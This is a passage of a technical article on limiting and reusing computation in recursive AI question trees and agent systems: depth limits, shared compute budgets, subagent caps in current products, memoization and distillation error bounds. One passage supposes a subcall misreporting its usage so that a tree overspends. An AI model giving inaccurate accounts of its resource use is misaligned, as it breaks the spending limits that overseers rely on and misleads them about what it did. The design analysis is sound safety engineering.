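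| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 ($1.65) | 68.7 ($1.10) | 32.0 ($0.80) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

Much of the improvement over the plain models comes from the programming session. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents are too long for either model to read directly, GPT-5 scores 88 without any subcalls. Subcalls matter more on OOLONG, because the labels depend on what each entry means. Without subcalls, the root has to rely on code that searches for keywords.

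For GPT-5, the clearest benefit from going beyond depth 1 is on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rises from 58 to 76 and the cost from 33 to 39 cents. That benchmark has only 20 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The other changes are small or inconsistent. The rise from 91.3 to 92.0 on BrowseComp-Plus is one more correct answer out of 150, and the CodeQA score rises at depth 2 and goes back down at depth 3.

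Qwen3-Coder loses 22 points on OOLONG between depths 1 and 2, and its CodeQA score falls with every added level. But on BrowseComp-Plus, it gives 35 more correct answers at depth 2 than at depth 1. Its unweighted average across the four tests drops only from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower average at higher depths to faulty code. Qwen3-Coder often makes syntax errors, and at depth 2 or more the models below the root also write code, so they can make the same errors.

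The depth setting is only a maximum, and how much of it is used depends on the root, so costs do not grow as the formula might suggest. Average costs are a poor guide to the cost of one task. GPT-5's average of $1.10 on OOLONG at depth 2 has a standard deviation of $3.25. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run of their system cost less than the median run of the plain model, but a few runs with difficulty reaching an answer pushed the system's average above the plain model's median. The paper gives the same average and standard deviation for GPT-5's depth 3 costs on BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG, which may be a copying error, so those figures should be treated with some caution.

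How the model splits a task can matter more than another level of recursion. Zhang and colleagues also tried depth 1 on LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems with interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent with the recursive system, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 per cent. With hints about how to break up the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 per cent and the mathematics score to 32.0 per cent, still at depth 1.

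### A test in which more depth hurt

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other openly available models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added depth 2. One test, S-NIAH, asks the model to find a single fact hidden in a long, irrelevant text. The other was OOLONG, with texts of up to 65,536 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Wang ran each setting once on 20 examples, with these scores out of 100:

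| Setting | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

No score improved between depths 1 and 2, but the differences are small for 20 examples. DeepSeek's fall from 85 to 70 on S-NIAH means three fewer correct answers, which could easily be chance. The larger gap between the models alone and the recursive system is better evidence that subcalls lower scores when the model can already do the task in one step. DeepSeek found the hidden fact all 20 times alone and 14 times at depth 2. Kimi lost more than 26 points on OOLONG as soon as it used the recursive system.

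DeepSeek's improvement from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG with depth 1 may reflect better formatting more than better reasoning. Wang presents the result as a strong case for depth 1, but also reports in a log of the project's problems that the plain model had found the answers and lost marks for writing long explanations where the test required a fixed format.

Response time rose much faster than accuracy fell. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to answer an S-NIAH question alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Its token use fell from about 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and that others got stuck in slow chains of calls. One OOLONG run at depth 2 took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens because the model kept making new calls to recheck answers it already had. Some of the delay comes from the software. Zhang and colleagues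 note that their system makes its calls one at a time and running them in parallel could make it much faster.

One of DeepSeek's errors at depth 2 resembles the missing-context error in the "100 + 100" chain. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, the system replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and unrelated to the text. Wang attributes this to deep recursion weakening the model's hold on the text. A subcall that received the question without the right passage could produce the same error, though Wang's report does not establish whether this happened. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it specified magic numbers "for unknown" and did not name the item to look up.

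Both papers report that a second level of recursion can lower OOLONG scores when the model often makes mistakes with code or formatting. This may not hold for recursion in general, since GPT-5 kept or slightly improved its OOLONG score at the same depth. Training can also reduce the mistakes. After Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 example runs, its scores in the recursive system rose by a median of 28.3 per cent and it ran more than three times as fast. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025, so newer ones may handle extra levels better.

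Even at depth 1, this system has no fixed ceiling on cost. The root's memory limits how many turns it can take. If each turn added 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token limit would allow 136 turns. But the code written in a single turn can make thousands of subcalls in a loop. Zhang and colleagues list exploding subcall costs as an unsolved problem, and Wang calls for better ways to stop redundant calls.

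## Compute budgets passed to subcalls

A compute budget limits the total work directly, whereas a depth limit leaves it open because each node can make any number of subcalls. The top node receives a fixed budget, and every node below it is limited to part of that budget.

### The rule and its accounts

Ought writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. To enforce the limit in a tree, it gives every node a budget. When H makes a subcall, she specifies the most it may use. The subcall returns its reply and the amount it used, which is subtracted from H's budget.

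Ought credits this rule to Paul Christiano's code for ALBA, a proposed way to train AI systems that keep to human aims. In *alba*, Christiano calls the system theoretical and says it has "deal-breaking problems". He wrote the code to make the proposal precise and ran it with stand-ins for the powerful AI that ALBA would need.

In outline, the rule works like this:

```
answer(question, budget):              (budget is at least 1)
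    left = budget - 1                  (pay for this node)
    while left is at least 1 and H wants to ask something:
        H picks a subquestion s and a grant g, from 1 up to left
        reply, used = answer(s, g)
        left = left - used
    return H's answer, and budget - left
```

One unit pays for everything that a node does itself, so this budget counts nodes. Suppose that a node starts with 100 units and makes one subcall:

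| Event | Units H can use | Units held for the subcall |
|---|---|---|
| H receives the question | 100 | 0 |
| H pays 1 for her own step | 99 | 0 |
| H grants the subcall up to 40 | 59 | 40 |
| The subcall reports that it used 25 | 74 | 0 |

The 25 units cover the whole branch. The subcall might have used 1 unit for its own step, 14 for one further subcall and 10 for another. The 15 unused units go back to H, who can use them for her next subquestion.

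### Why the run stays within its budget and halts

In the proof, each unit is either spent or belongs to exactly one node. The 40 units in the example belong to the subcall until it returns. Let B be the top node's budget, T the number of units spent so far in the whole tree, and A the number still unspent.

1. At the start, T = 0 and A = B.
2. When a node pays for a step, T rises and A falls by the same amount.
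3. A grant moves units from parent to child, and a refund moves them back. Neither changes T or A.

So T + A = B at every moment. Because no node can spend units it does not have, A never drops below zero and T never exceeds B. The bound also applies to unfinished runs, and it holds whether subcalls run one at a time or in parallel.

The run must end if every node deducts at least one unit from the budget before it starts and each H finishes her own step. With a budget of B, at most B nodes can start, and at most B − 1 of them are subcalls. This holds however H splits questions. She can repeat questions or ask for 351 * 5020 when she wants 351 * 5019, and the run will still end, though the answer may be a guess from whichever copy had the last unit.

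A budget guarantees termination only if every step uses at least a fixed minimum amount. If the first node in a chain used half a unit, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the chain could continue forever on a budget of one unit. Steps that use none of the budget cause the same problem. For example, a token budget does not stop a model from starting a program that runs forever without using tokens.

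The reports also have to be true. If a subcall used 25 units but reported 5, the node in the example would have 94 left instead of 74, and the tree could overspend by 20. Having the software measure use is therefore safer than relying on H's reports.

### Splitting a budget and copying a limit

A budget fixes the maximum number of nodes, but H determines how they are arranged. Suppose the top node has a budget of 1,023 calls. It uses 1 and gives half of the remaining 1,022 to each of two subcalls. Each of those has 511, uses 1 and gives 255 to each of its own two subcalls. The next budgets are 127, 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the tree is a full binary tree with ten levels. If each node instead passes everything it has left to a single subcall, the budgets run 1,023, 1,022, 1,021 and so on down to 1, and the tree is a chain of 1,023 nodes.

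| What each node does after paying 1 | Levels | Nodes on the lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 unit to each of as many subcalls as it can afford | 2 | 1,022 |
| Gives half to each of two subcalls | 10 | 512 |
| Gives 1 unit to one subcall and the rest to another | 512 | 2 |
| Gives everything to one subcall | 1,023 | 1 |

All four trees have 1,023 nodes. H can also mix these patterns, with a long chain for one subquestion and a quick answer for the next.

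With a depth counter, each subcall receives its parent's full count minus one, rather than a share of it. A counter of 9 allows 1,023 nodes if each node makes two subcalls, but 1,111,111,111 if each makes ten. A budget of 1,023 split equally among ten subcalls gives each one 102 units, and each of their subcalls gets 10. After using 1 unit itself, each of those can make nine subcalls of 1 unit each. The tree stops at four levels and 1,011 nodes, with 12 units left over from rounding.

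Since a depth limit gives each subcall a copy of the same counter, H can also ask an extra subquestion without lowering the counter for her other subcalls. With a budget, any unit she gives to one subquestion is unavailable to the others until the subcall returns it. She has to judge how much work each subquestion deserves, which she doesn't have to do under a depth limit.

### Refunds, and whether subcalls run together

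The multiplication tree for 351 * 5019 has 12 nodes. The branches for 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019 have five nodes each, and 1 * 5019 is a single node. Suppose the top node has no information about these sizes and gives all three subcalls the same budget. Each share must be at least 5 units, so the top node needs 16, including one for itself. If there are no refunds, the four units that 1 * 5019 does not use are lost.

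With refunds, and with subcalls that run one after another, 12 units are enough. The top node uses 1 and passes the other 11 to 300 * 5019, which uses 5. It passes the remaining 6 to 50 * 5019, which also uses 5, and the last unit to 1 * 5019. H never has to estimate how many units a subquestion will need. But this works only if each subcall stops once it has an answer. If the first subcall looped, it would use all 11 units and leave none for the other two. H could prevent this by passing the first subcall only 5, but then she would have to estimate again.

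If the three subcalls run in parallel, H has to set their shares before she sees any reply. Equal shares again take 16 units at the start. The tree still uses only 12 of them, and the top node gets four back, but too late to help the other two branches, so they can only be used for a follow-up question. The answer does come sooner, though. If each node took one minute, the tree would take four minutes in parallel, one for each level, instead of 12 in sequence.

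### One pool or separate allowances

With a shared pool, each node takes one unit from a common balance when it starts, so there is no need to choose shares in advance. Twelve units are then enough for the multiplication tree in whatever order its nodes run, even if the branches run in parallel.

However, one runaway branch can drain the pool while the other branches are still working. Answers can also depend on timing. If the pool held only 11 units and the branches ran in parallel, the node left without a unit might be 3 * 9 in one run and 5 * 5000 in the next. With separate allowances, the work in a branch depends only on its question, its grant and the choices that H makes there, so a researcher can rerun that branch alone to check it.

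A pool also needs a single record of spending that every node uses. Microsoft describes a failure without one in tests of TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. One agent searched the web and a second summarized its findings. They ran as separate programs under a joint cap of $2, but each program counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 without failing a check.

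The software had copied the budget as if it were a depth counter. The error grows with the number of copies, so a tree of 1,023 agents under the same faulty cap could spend $2,046. Microsoft fixed the problem by moving the count into one shared ledger, which already includes the first agent's spending when the summarizer starts.

### Budgets that grow later

So far, each node has closed once it replied. Ought also considers workspaces that stay open. A workspace starts with an empty answer, and successive workers each improve the answer slightly or pass if they see no improvement to make. When a reply changes, the software marks the parent workspace as stale, meaning another worker should look at it.

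Ought says it is not obvious how budgets should work here, and offers a "best guess". A new workspace receives a small part of its parent's budget. The parent can add to this later, which marks the workspace as stale so that a worker can use the extra units. A workspace can also return any budget it does not need. For example, H could give five units to each of four questions about the risks of a plan, read the first replies, and put the rest of her budget into the most worrying one.

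The spending proof still holds, because a later increase is just another transfer from parent to child. The halting proof fails if passing uses no budget, because the software could keep cycling through the workspaces forever. Deducting some budget for each pass would prevent this, as would stopping the run after a full round of passes.

A parent also needs budget to use a better answer. Suppose that a parent gives its last units to a child, and the child then corrects its reply. The software marks the parent as stale, but there is no budget left to edit it. The run could then end with the old answer at the top of the tree and the correction one level below. Each parent would have to keep some of its budget in reserve to avoid this.

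### What to return when the budget runs out

A node that runs out should still reply, since the node above is waiting for it. Suppose that the node for 3 * 5019 has three units. It pays 1 for itself and buys 3 * 5000 and 3 * 10, but cannot afford 3 * 9. It has several ways to respond:

- It could return 15,030, the sum of the replies it has. The top node would then answer 1,758,969, which is too low by 2,700, without any warning.
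- It could report only that it ran out. This is honest, but it throws away three units of work, and a fresh attempt would cost four.
- It could return "15,030 so far, with 3 * 9 still to add". The node above could then ask for 3 * 9 with one more unit, and add 27 to get the correct 15,057.

The labelled partial answer is best here because multiplication splits into parts that H can add. Half of an argument about whether a plan is safe may be much less useful, and the missing half might reverse the conclusion. Even so, if the reply states what is missing, the parent can decide whether to spend more compute.

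Retries are also safer under a budget than under a depth limit, because each one uses up part of the parent's remaining budget.

The software must leave H enough budget to write her reply. In the scheme above, the unit deducted from a node's budget at the start covers this. A system that measures its budget in tokens has to reserve some for the reply, or a model may run out halfway through its answer.

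### Whether H can see her budget

If a node's input includes its budget of three units, the node can report after using one unit that 3 * 5019 needs four. Without that information, it can report the shortfall only after using all three. Knowing the budget also helps H choose between a rough answer and a careful one.

Ought passes this information along even in a simpler scheme without subcalls, in which a series of workers improves one answer. For three calls, it writes:

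```
f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))
```

The innermost worker goes first, with two calls remaining after hers and only the placeholder "init" to build on. The last worker sees that zero calls remain, so she knows she has to finish the answer rather than leave notes for a successor.

Hiding the budget has a theoretical advantage, though. If H asks the same questions whatever her budget is, then, as with depth limits, the probability that some node runs out of budget bounds how far the answers can differ from those of HCH, the unbounded tree. H could still make grants without seeing a number by asking the software to give a subcall half of whatever she has left.

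If H can see her budget, she may ask entirely different questions with 1,000 units than with 100, and the comparison with HCH no longer holds. With separate allowances, her answers are still well defined, because an answer on a budget of 100 depends only on answers on budgets of 99 or less. But they may not approach HCH's answers as the budget grows.

When nodes share a pool and can see its balance, a node that sees the balance fall quickly can infer that other branches are busy. This gives it information about the rest of the tree, although it is supposed to see only its own question and the replies to its subquestions.

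### Limits in current agent systems

Several AI products now let a model hand parts of a task to subagents, which are model instances with their own instructions and working memory. In some, subagents can start their own subagents. This creates a tree much like the ones above, except that the nodes can also search files, run programs and change things outside the tree.

Three of these products are Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic; Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI; and the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Their makers document these default limits:

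| System | Levels of subagents | Subagents at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in a session |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 open threads |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active children for each agent |

Users can change these settings. OpenAI's September 2026 settings table for Codex still lists a cap on simultaneous threads but no longer lists a nesting limit, though Codex may still enforce one.

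Claude Code and OpenClaw enforce the nesting limit by withholding the tool that starts subagents. A Claude Code subagent at the third level normally cannot delegate, so it does the work itself and returns a summary. A subagent that inherits the whole conversation keeps the tool in its list but gets an error if it calls it.

A cap on simultaneous subagents limits the rate of compute use but not the total. If 20 subagents were running at all times and each took one minute, a session would run 1,200 in an hour. Anthropic states that Claude Code has no limit on the total number of subagents in a session. Their requests count towards the user's ordinary usage limits, which act as a shared budget outside the call tree. Claude Code can also limit the number of turns a subagent takes. If a subagent reaches this limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial, and the main model can resume the subagent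 later.

OpenClaw copies its limit on children to each agent, so every agent can have five active children. Five full levels would contain 3,905 subagents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). According to OpenClaw's documentation, a nested agent with children gets its own "execution budget", and those children do not use up the top session's slots. This budget limits the number of simultaneous runs, not the amount of computation. A separate setting limits how many runs can execute at once, with a default of eight, but the documentation describes it in one place as a global cap and in another as a limit for each agent that starts subagents. If the cap is global, most of those 3,905 subagents would have to wait.

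Codex also has code for a budget that covers a whole run. OpenAI merged it in three parts in June 2026. *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* (rka-oai, 2026) sets out the options, with an example limit of 100,000 weighted tokens. In that example, each token the model writes counts as 1 unit, each token it reads counts as 0.1, and input cached from an earlier request does not count. A response that reads 20,000 uncached tokens and writes 3,000 would use 5,000 units, so 20 such responses would use up the budget.

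rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] rollout budget implementation (2/N)*, adds a single ledger for the main agent and its subagents. The software charges the ledger after each response and regularly tells every agent how much remains in the shared budget, by default after each tenth of the total. If a user undoes part of a conversation, the budget does not go back up, because the model has already done the work. An automated review of an early version warned that a resumed session would start again with a full budget. That would break the spending proof in the same way as Microsoft's bug, with the extra copy appearing over time instead of across agents.

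Codex deducts usage from the budget after each response, so a run can exceed its limit. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, calls the limit a "soft boundary". Once the budget runs out, agents in the middle of a response can finish it, and each stops the next time Codex records its usage. If six agents were each writing a 5,000-unit response when only one unit remained, the run would end 29,999 units over its limit. Codex also aborts the agent's turn without asking for a final summary, so the user may never receive an answer based on the unfinished work.

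Microsoft's TokenOps checks before each call instead. It estimates the most the call could cost from the input length and the maximum reply length. If this exceeds the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the maximum reply length or stops the run. The check is strict only if every program reads the shared ledger before each call, which adds a short delay. By default, programs on separate machines use a local copy and update the ledger afterwards, so they can still overspend slightly.

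TokenOps also tries to get an answer before the budget runs out. When about 80 per cent has been spent, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and adds the instruction "answer from what you have". These decisions follow fixed rules, because Microsoft does not want a model to decide whether to stop itself. The system can also cap the number of steps, but Microsoft considers this a poor substitute for a cap on cost, since one step can use thousands of tokens and another very few.

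In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, TokenOps cut the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. That increase is partly due to how Microsoft measured success, since a run without controls that reached a good answer still counted as a failure if it cost too much. Neither result shows whether the cheaper answers were as accurate, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

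## Reusing answers: memoization and trained models

Limits on depth and compute make a question tree stop, but they don't prevent it from computing the same answer many times. A lookup table can store answers for reuse, and a trained model can also answer questions that only resemble earlier ones. Christiano's code for ALBA includes a "memoizer", which he describes as a very simple "learning" algorithm. It records what an agent does in each situation and calls the agent only in new situations. Christiano writes that this version will work, but that it would be hard to get it to do anything. In the full proposal, a real learning algorithm replaces the memoizer.

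### A table of answers

Memoization adds a lookup before each question and a new entry after it:

```
answer(question):
    if the table has an answer to this question:
        return that answer
    subquestions = whatever H chooses to ask
    replies = answer(s) for each subquestion s
    reply = H's answer, given the replies
    store reply in the table under this question
    return reply
```

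Fibonacci numbers show how much this can save. The sequence starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose H knows the first two numbers and finds any other by asking for the two before it. The tree for the 30th number, 832,040, has 1,664,079 nodes, and H works out the third number 317,811 times. But the tree contains only 30 different questions, so with a table H works on each once, and the other 27 requests are lookups.

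One of the toy problems from 2018 has the same overlap. Christiano and colleagues give the model a list of 64 variables, most defined by applying a function to two earlier variables, and ask for the value of one. A plain recursion repeatedly recomputes shared variables, but storing the values in a table takes at most 64 entries.

Other trees have no repeated questions. The sum over strings with sixty stars never produces the same pattern twice, so a table saves no work. The 12 questions in the tree for 351 * 5019 are all different too, but their answers can help with a later question. If somebody then asks for 352 * 5019, the table already has 300 * 5019 and 50 * 5019, so H has to work on only five questions instead of 15.

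### Storing actions instead of answers

A table can also store H's individual actions. Ought suggests saving each response that H gives to a workspace and checking the saved responses before calling H again. This is most useful with pointers, because if H chose an action without reading the data behind a pointer, the same action is right whatever the data are.

Ought's example is finding the length of a list. Four stored actions could be enough:

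| What H sees | What H does |
|---|---|
| "How long is list #1?" | Views #1 |
| The same question, and #1 is empty | Replies "zero" |
| The same question, and #1 is an item #2 followed by a list #3 | Asks "How long is list #3?" |
| The same question, and the reply to her subquestion is #4 | Replies "one more than #4" |

A list of a million items takes 3,000,002 actions, but H supplies only four of them, and those four work for a list of any length. The software still carries out the other three million, so the table saves human labour but doesn't shrink the tree.

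Tables of actions and tables of answers need different labels for their entries. The question "How long is list #1?" calls for the same first action whichever list the pointer refers to, so a table of actions has to ignore any data that H did not read. The answer usually differs from list to list, so a table of answers has to take account of the data behind the pointer. If the software filed answers under the visible words alone, it would return the first list's length for every later list.

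### Catching loops

The basic table doesn't stop a loop, because a question in a loop never gets an answer to store. To fix this, the software can mark a question "in progress" when a node starts on it and remove the mark when the node replies. If nodes run one at a time and a subcall repeats a marked question, that question must already be above the subcall in the tree. The software can then report a loop instead of starting another node.

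In the earlier "100 + 100" chain, H2 would see the loop at once from the mark, without reading a list of all the questions above her. She could then try another method, and H3 would never have to guess 150.

Parallel branches complicate this. Suppose the top node asks A and B at the same time, and the node working on A also asks B. The mark on B then means only that A should wait for the answer. But if the node working on B also asks A, both wait forever. The software has to record which questions are waiting for which others and check for cycles.

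Logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules, has a fuller version of this method called tabling. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and a program has to list every town reachable from A. Its rule is to take the towns one road away and add every town reachable from those. Ordinary recursion would look up A, B, C, then A again, without end. With tabling, the software detects the second request for A and returns the towns it has found for A so far. At first there are none, so the list for C contains only A, the list for B contains C and A, and the list for A contains all three towns. The software then updates the lists for B and C, and stops when another pass adds nothing.

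This procedure reaches the least fixed point because a longer list for one town can only lengthen the lists for the others. In the case where H reverses her copy's answer, the procedure would never settle.

Loop detection can also interrupt a process that would have finished. If an H answers a question herself only one time in ten and relays it otherwise, software that treats the first relay as a loop will report a loop in 90 per cent of runs.

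The check misses paraphrases, because software that compares questions word for word will treat "What is 100 + 100?" and "What do you get if you add 100 to itself?" as different questions. A step counter in each question has the same effect, because it makes every repeat look new. The chain that goes from 351 * 5020 to 351 * 5021 and so on never repeats a question in any wording, so only a depth limit or a budget will stop it.

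Ought mentions software that learns when two questions probably have the same meaning. This would catch more loops and reuse more answers, but a false match is worse than a missed one, which only wastes work. With a false match, someone who asks whether a toy is safe for toddlers could get the answer for teenagers.

### When a stored answer doesn't fit

In the road example, the first list for C contained only town A. That was enough to complete A's list, but somebody who starts from C can reach all three towns. If the software had stored C's first list as final, it would have answered every later question about C incorrectly. Tabling software avoids this by waiting until all the lists in the loop stop changing before it treats any of them as complete.

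The same applies whenever an answer depends on the node's ancestors. H may have replied "I could not make progress" only because of a loop further up, or changed her approach after reading the list of earlier questions. Such a reply is safe to reuse only below the same ancestors. Chess programs face this problem because a position that repeats an earlier one can count as a draw, so its value depends on the moves that led to it.

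Chess programs also store how many moves ahead they searched from each position. They reuse a stored score only if that search was at least as deep as the one they now need. A table for a question tree has to record budgets for the same reason. Suppose the table holds a partial answer to 3 * 5019, computed with a budget of three units. If another node later allots four units to the same question, the software should work it out again.

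Reusing an answer produced with a budget of 1,000 units when the same question is asked with a budget of only 10 often improves the reply without extra computation. But the reply then depends on whether another branch happened to ask the question first, so a researcher who reruns one branch alone may get a different result unless she also restores the table of stored answers as it was at the time. A larger budget also does not guarantee a better answer, as the falling scores at greater depth in Wang's tests suggest.

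Each lookup must also use a small amount of the budget. Otherwise, a faulty node could repeat it forever, as it could any other step that uses no budget.

Answers about the outside world can go out of date. Ought considers it acceptable to treat a source such as Wikipedia as fixed if it changes slowly compared with the time needed to solve a problem. For information that changes faster, Ought suggests recording which parts of the computation used each observation. When an observation changes, the software can mark those parts as stale and rerun only those.

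### One error, many copies

A wrong entry reaches every node that looks it up. If H makes a mistake on the third Fibonacci number, every later number in the table will probably be wrong too, and H won't compute the third number again, which might have exposed the mistake.

Even so, a table can make the final answer more reliable, because H has fewer chances to make a mistake. If each node has a one per cent chance of error, as in the multiplication example, computing the 30th Fibonacci number with a table takes 30 nodes and gives the right answer about 74 per cent of the time. Computing it without a table takes more than 1.6 million nodes, so the answer would almost never be right.

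The table does harm when H repeats a question to guard against errors. If she asks three copies the same question and takes the majority answer, she is misled only if at least two are wrong, so an independent error rate of one per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent. With a table, the second and third requests return the first reply, and the error rate stays at one per cent.

Christiano's "reliability amplification" depends on such retries. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes it as a complement to capability amplification that aims to make mistakes extremely rare. In CeSIA's example, three instances of one language model analyse the same patient's symptoms separately. If they shared a memo table, the second and third would retrieve the first diagnosis. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote on which proposals to approve. They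 vote because open questions can have many good answers, so three sound copies might never give the same one.

The software could combine both methods by collecting three fresh answers to each question and storing the most common one. For the 30th Fibonacci number, this would take 90 nodes instead of 30 and raise the chance of a correct result from 74 to about 99 per cent.

Those figures assume that copies make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful for AI models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that the mistakes of different models become more similar as the models become more capable. If all copies shared half of the errors in the example, voting could not bring the error rate below 0.5 per cent. Retries can still be worthwhile. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on realistic budgets in the domain it studied,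 the overhead of step-by-step agent runs often outweighed their advantage over independent attempts.

Removing a bad entry is simple if its effects don't matter. The instructions for ALBA's memoizer include a command that deletes every stored entry. Keeping the sound answers would require a record of which entries each answer relied on, like the one Ought proposes for outdated observations.

### Training a model to replace a branch

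A table only helps with questions it contains. The sixty-star sum never repeats a question, so only something that can answer new questions will shorten the work. Christiano and colleagues relate their training method to dynamic programming, which solves a problem using a table of solutions to smaller problems. They compare their method with others that use neural networks in place of the table.

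A trained model makes the tree smaller only if it learns the answers that whole branches produce. If it learns H's individual steps instead, as a table of actions does, the tree stays the same size. The sixty-star tree has about 2.3 quintillion nodes, so a model that handled 90 per cent of them would leave 230 quadrillion for people, and one that handled them all would have to run 2.3 quintillion times.

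Distillation in stages trains a series of models, one for each level of the tree. The first model, X₀, is trained to copy the unaided H, and each later model, Xₖ, is trained to copy an H who can ask Xₖ₋₁ up to b subquestions. After k rounds, Xₖ approximates a tree with a depth limit of k.

Each training answer takes at most one use of H and b calls to a model, however deep the tree it stands for. With b = 3, ten rounds of 100,000 examples would take about four million calls, plus 100,000 answers from the unaided H at the start. Producing 100,000 answers from full trees with a depth limit of 10 would take nearly nine billion calls. After training, each question takes only one call to X₁₀.

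In practice, one round may add less than one level if the model does not fully learn the new answers, or more if it learns a shortcut that also works on harder questions.

Training could also preserve skills, which a table of answers cannot do. A critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a possible bottleneck in a system whose copies each run for at most one day in total and have not learned much mathematics beforehand. A table could give such a copy a finished theorem, but the copy would still need time to understand it. A trained model could carry an understanding of the theorem into the next round, if the answers it learned from were enough to teach that understanding.

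### How errors build up over rounds

Copying errors carry over from each round to the next. To bound the total, let eₖ be the highest chance, over all questions, that Xₖ gives a different answer from an exact tree of depth k. Let ε be the highest chance that a newly trained model gives a different answer from the amplified H it is copying.

1. X₀ copies H working alone, so e₀ ≤ ε.
2. In round k, H puts at most b subquestions to Xₖ₋₁. Each reply differs from the exact tree's reply with probability at most eₖ₋₁, so the chance that at least one differs is at most b·eₖ₋₁.
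3. If every reply matches, H gives the same answer as in the exact tree. Xₖ then adds its own copying error of at most ε.

Together, these steps give:

```
e_k ≤ ε + b·e_(k-1)
    ≤ ε·(1 + b + b² + ... + bᵏ)
```

The sum in brackets is the number of nodes in a full tree with depth limit k. Distillation avoids running all those nodes, but in the worst case the errors add up as if every node had run and might have failed. The table below uses b = 3 and ε = 0.01 per cent. Its last column assumes that H checks the replies she receives, so each wrong reply has only a one in ten chance of spoiling her answer.

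| Rounds after X₀ | Nodes in the full tree | Worst-case error | Error limit if H checks replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.013% |
| 2 | 13 | 0.13% | 0.014% |
| 5 | 364 | 3.64% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 88,573 | No useful limit | 0.014% |

Without checks, the copying error would have to be less than one in 8.8 million to keep the worst case below one per cent after ten rounds. With checks, if a fraction c of wrong replies still spoil H's answer, b in the formula becomes b·c, and the total error levels off as long as b·c is below 1. An H who asks three subquestions therefore has to catch more than two thirds of the wrong replies.

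Asking the question again is a natural way to check an answer, but a model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat its mistakes, just as a table of stored answers would. Drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities helps only with mistakes that the model doesn't make consistently.

The value of ε is also hard to know. A developer can measure a model's average error on test questions, but the proof needs an error limit that holds for every question H might ask. H may ask odd subquestions that were rare in training, and the error on those could be far above average. The proof also assumes that the first model copied the unaided H. A model that starts from arbitrary answers can settle on a bad fixed point.

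### The experiments of 2018

In the five toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, the hand-written H could split each problem but not solve it alone. The splitting ended at "primitive questions", which the software always answered immediately and correctly, so there were no errors at the bottom of the tree. The last column shows how many times the experiment called H.

| Problem | How H splits it | Primitive questions | Calls to H |
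|---|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after a shuffle is repeated up to 63 times | Do half the repeats, then the other half | Where does one shuffle move this item? | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable | Find the two variables in its definition | What is the definition? What is the function's value for these two numbers? | 6,000 |
| Find the label for a group of linked points | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that point | What is a random neighbour? Are these points connected? Does this point have a label? | 20,000 |
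| Find the distance between two points in a one-way network | Find the first stop and ask for the distance from there | What is a random neighbour? Is there a link? | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all strings that fit a pattern | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1 | What is the function's value for this string? | 10,000 |

Training needed so few calls to H because a second model, H′, learned to imitate how H split questions and combined replies. H′ then took over most of the work of producing training answers for X. X's replies kept changing as it learned, so H′ needed fresh examples from H throughout training.

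For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model directly on correct answers. It eventually solved the same problems but needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification reached similar accuracy with at most a modest slowdown, even though nobody gave X the correct answers to the full problems. This saved expert help, but each training question took about twice as much computation as in direct training, because the system called X and H′ between three and ten times to produce an answer.

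The two counts measure different kinds of help. A correct answer gives only the result, whereas a call to H shows part of a method, and somebody had to know a working method to write the program. Christiano and colleagues expect that learning to split questions will often be easier than learning to answer them, but that realistic tasks will need many more calls.

In the experiments, training started with problems of size 8 and moved towards size 64, with the size increasing only after X reached 85 per cent accuracy. Direct training needed the same gradual schedule. The researchers also chose the mix of questions so that X would get enough practice on every subquestion H might ask. For a real task, the developer would have to design that mix.

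Some of the speed came from reuse inside the model. X processed the description of a problem once and used the result for many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

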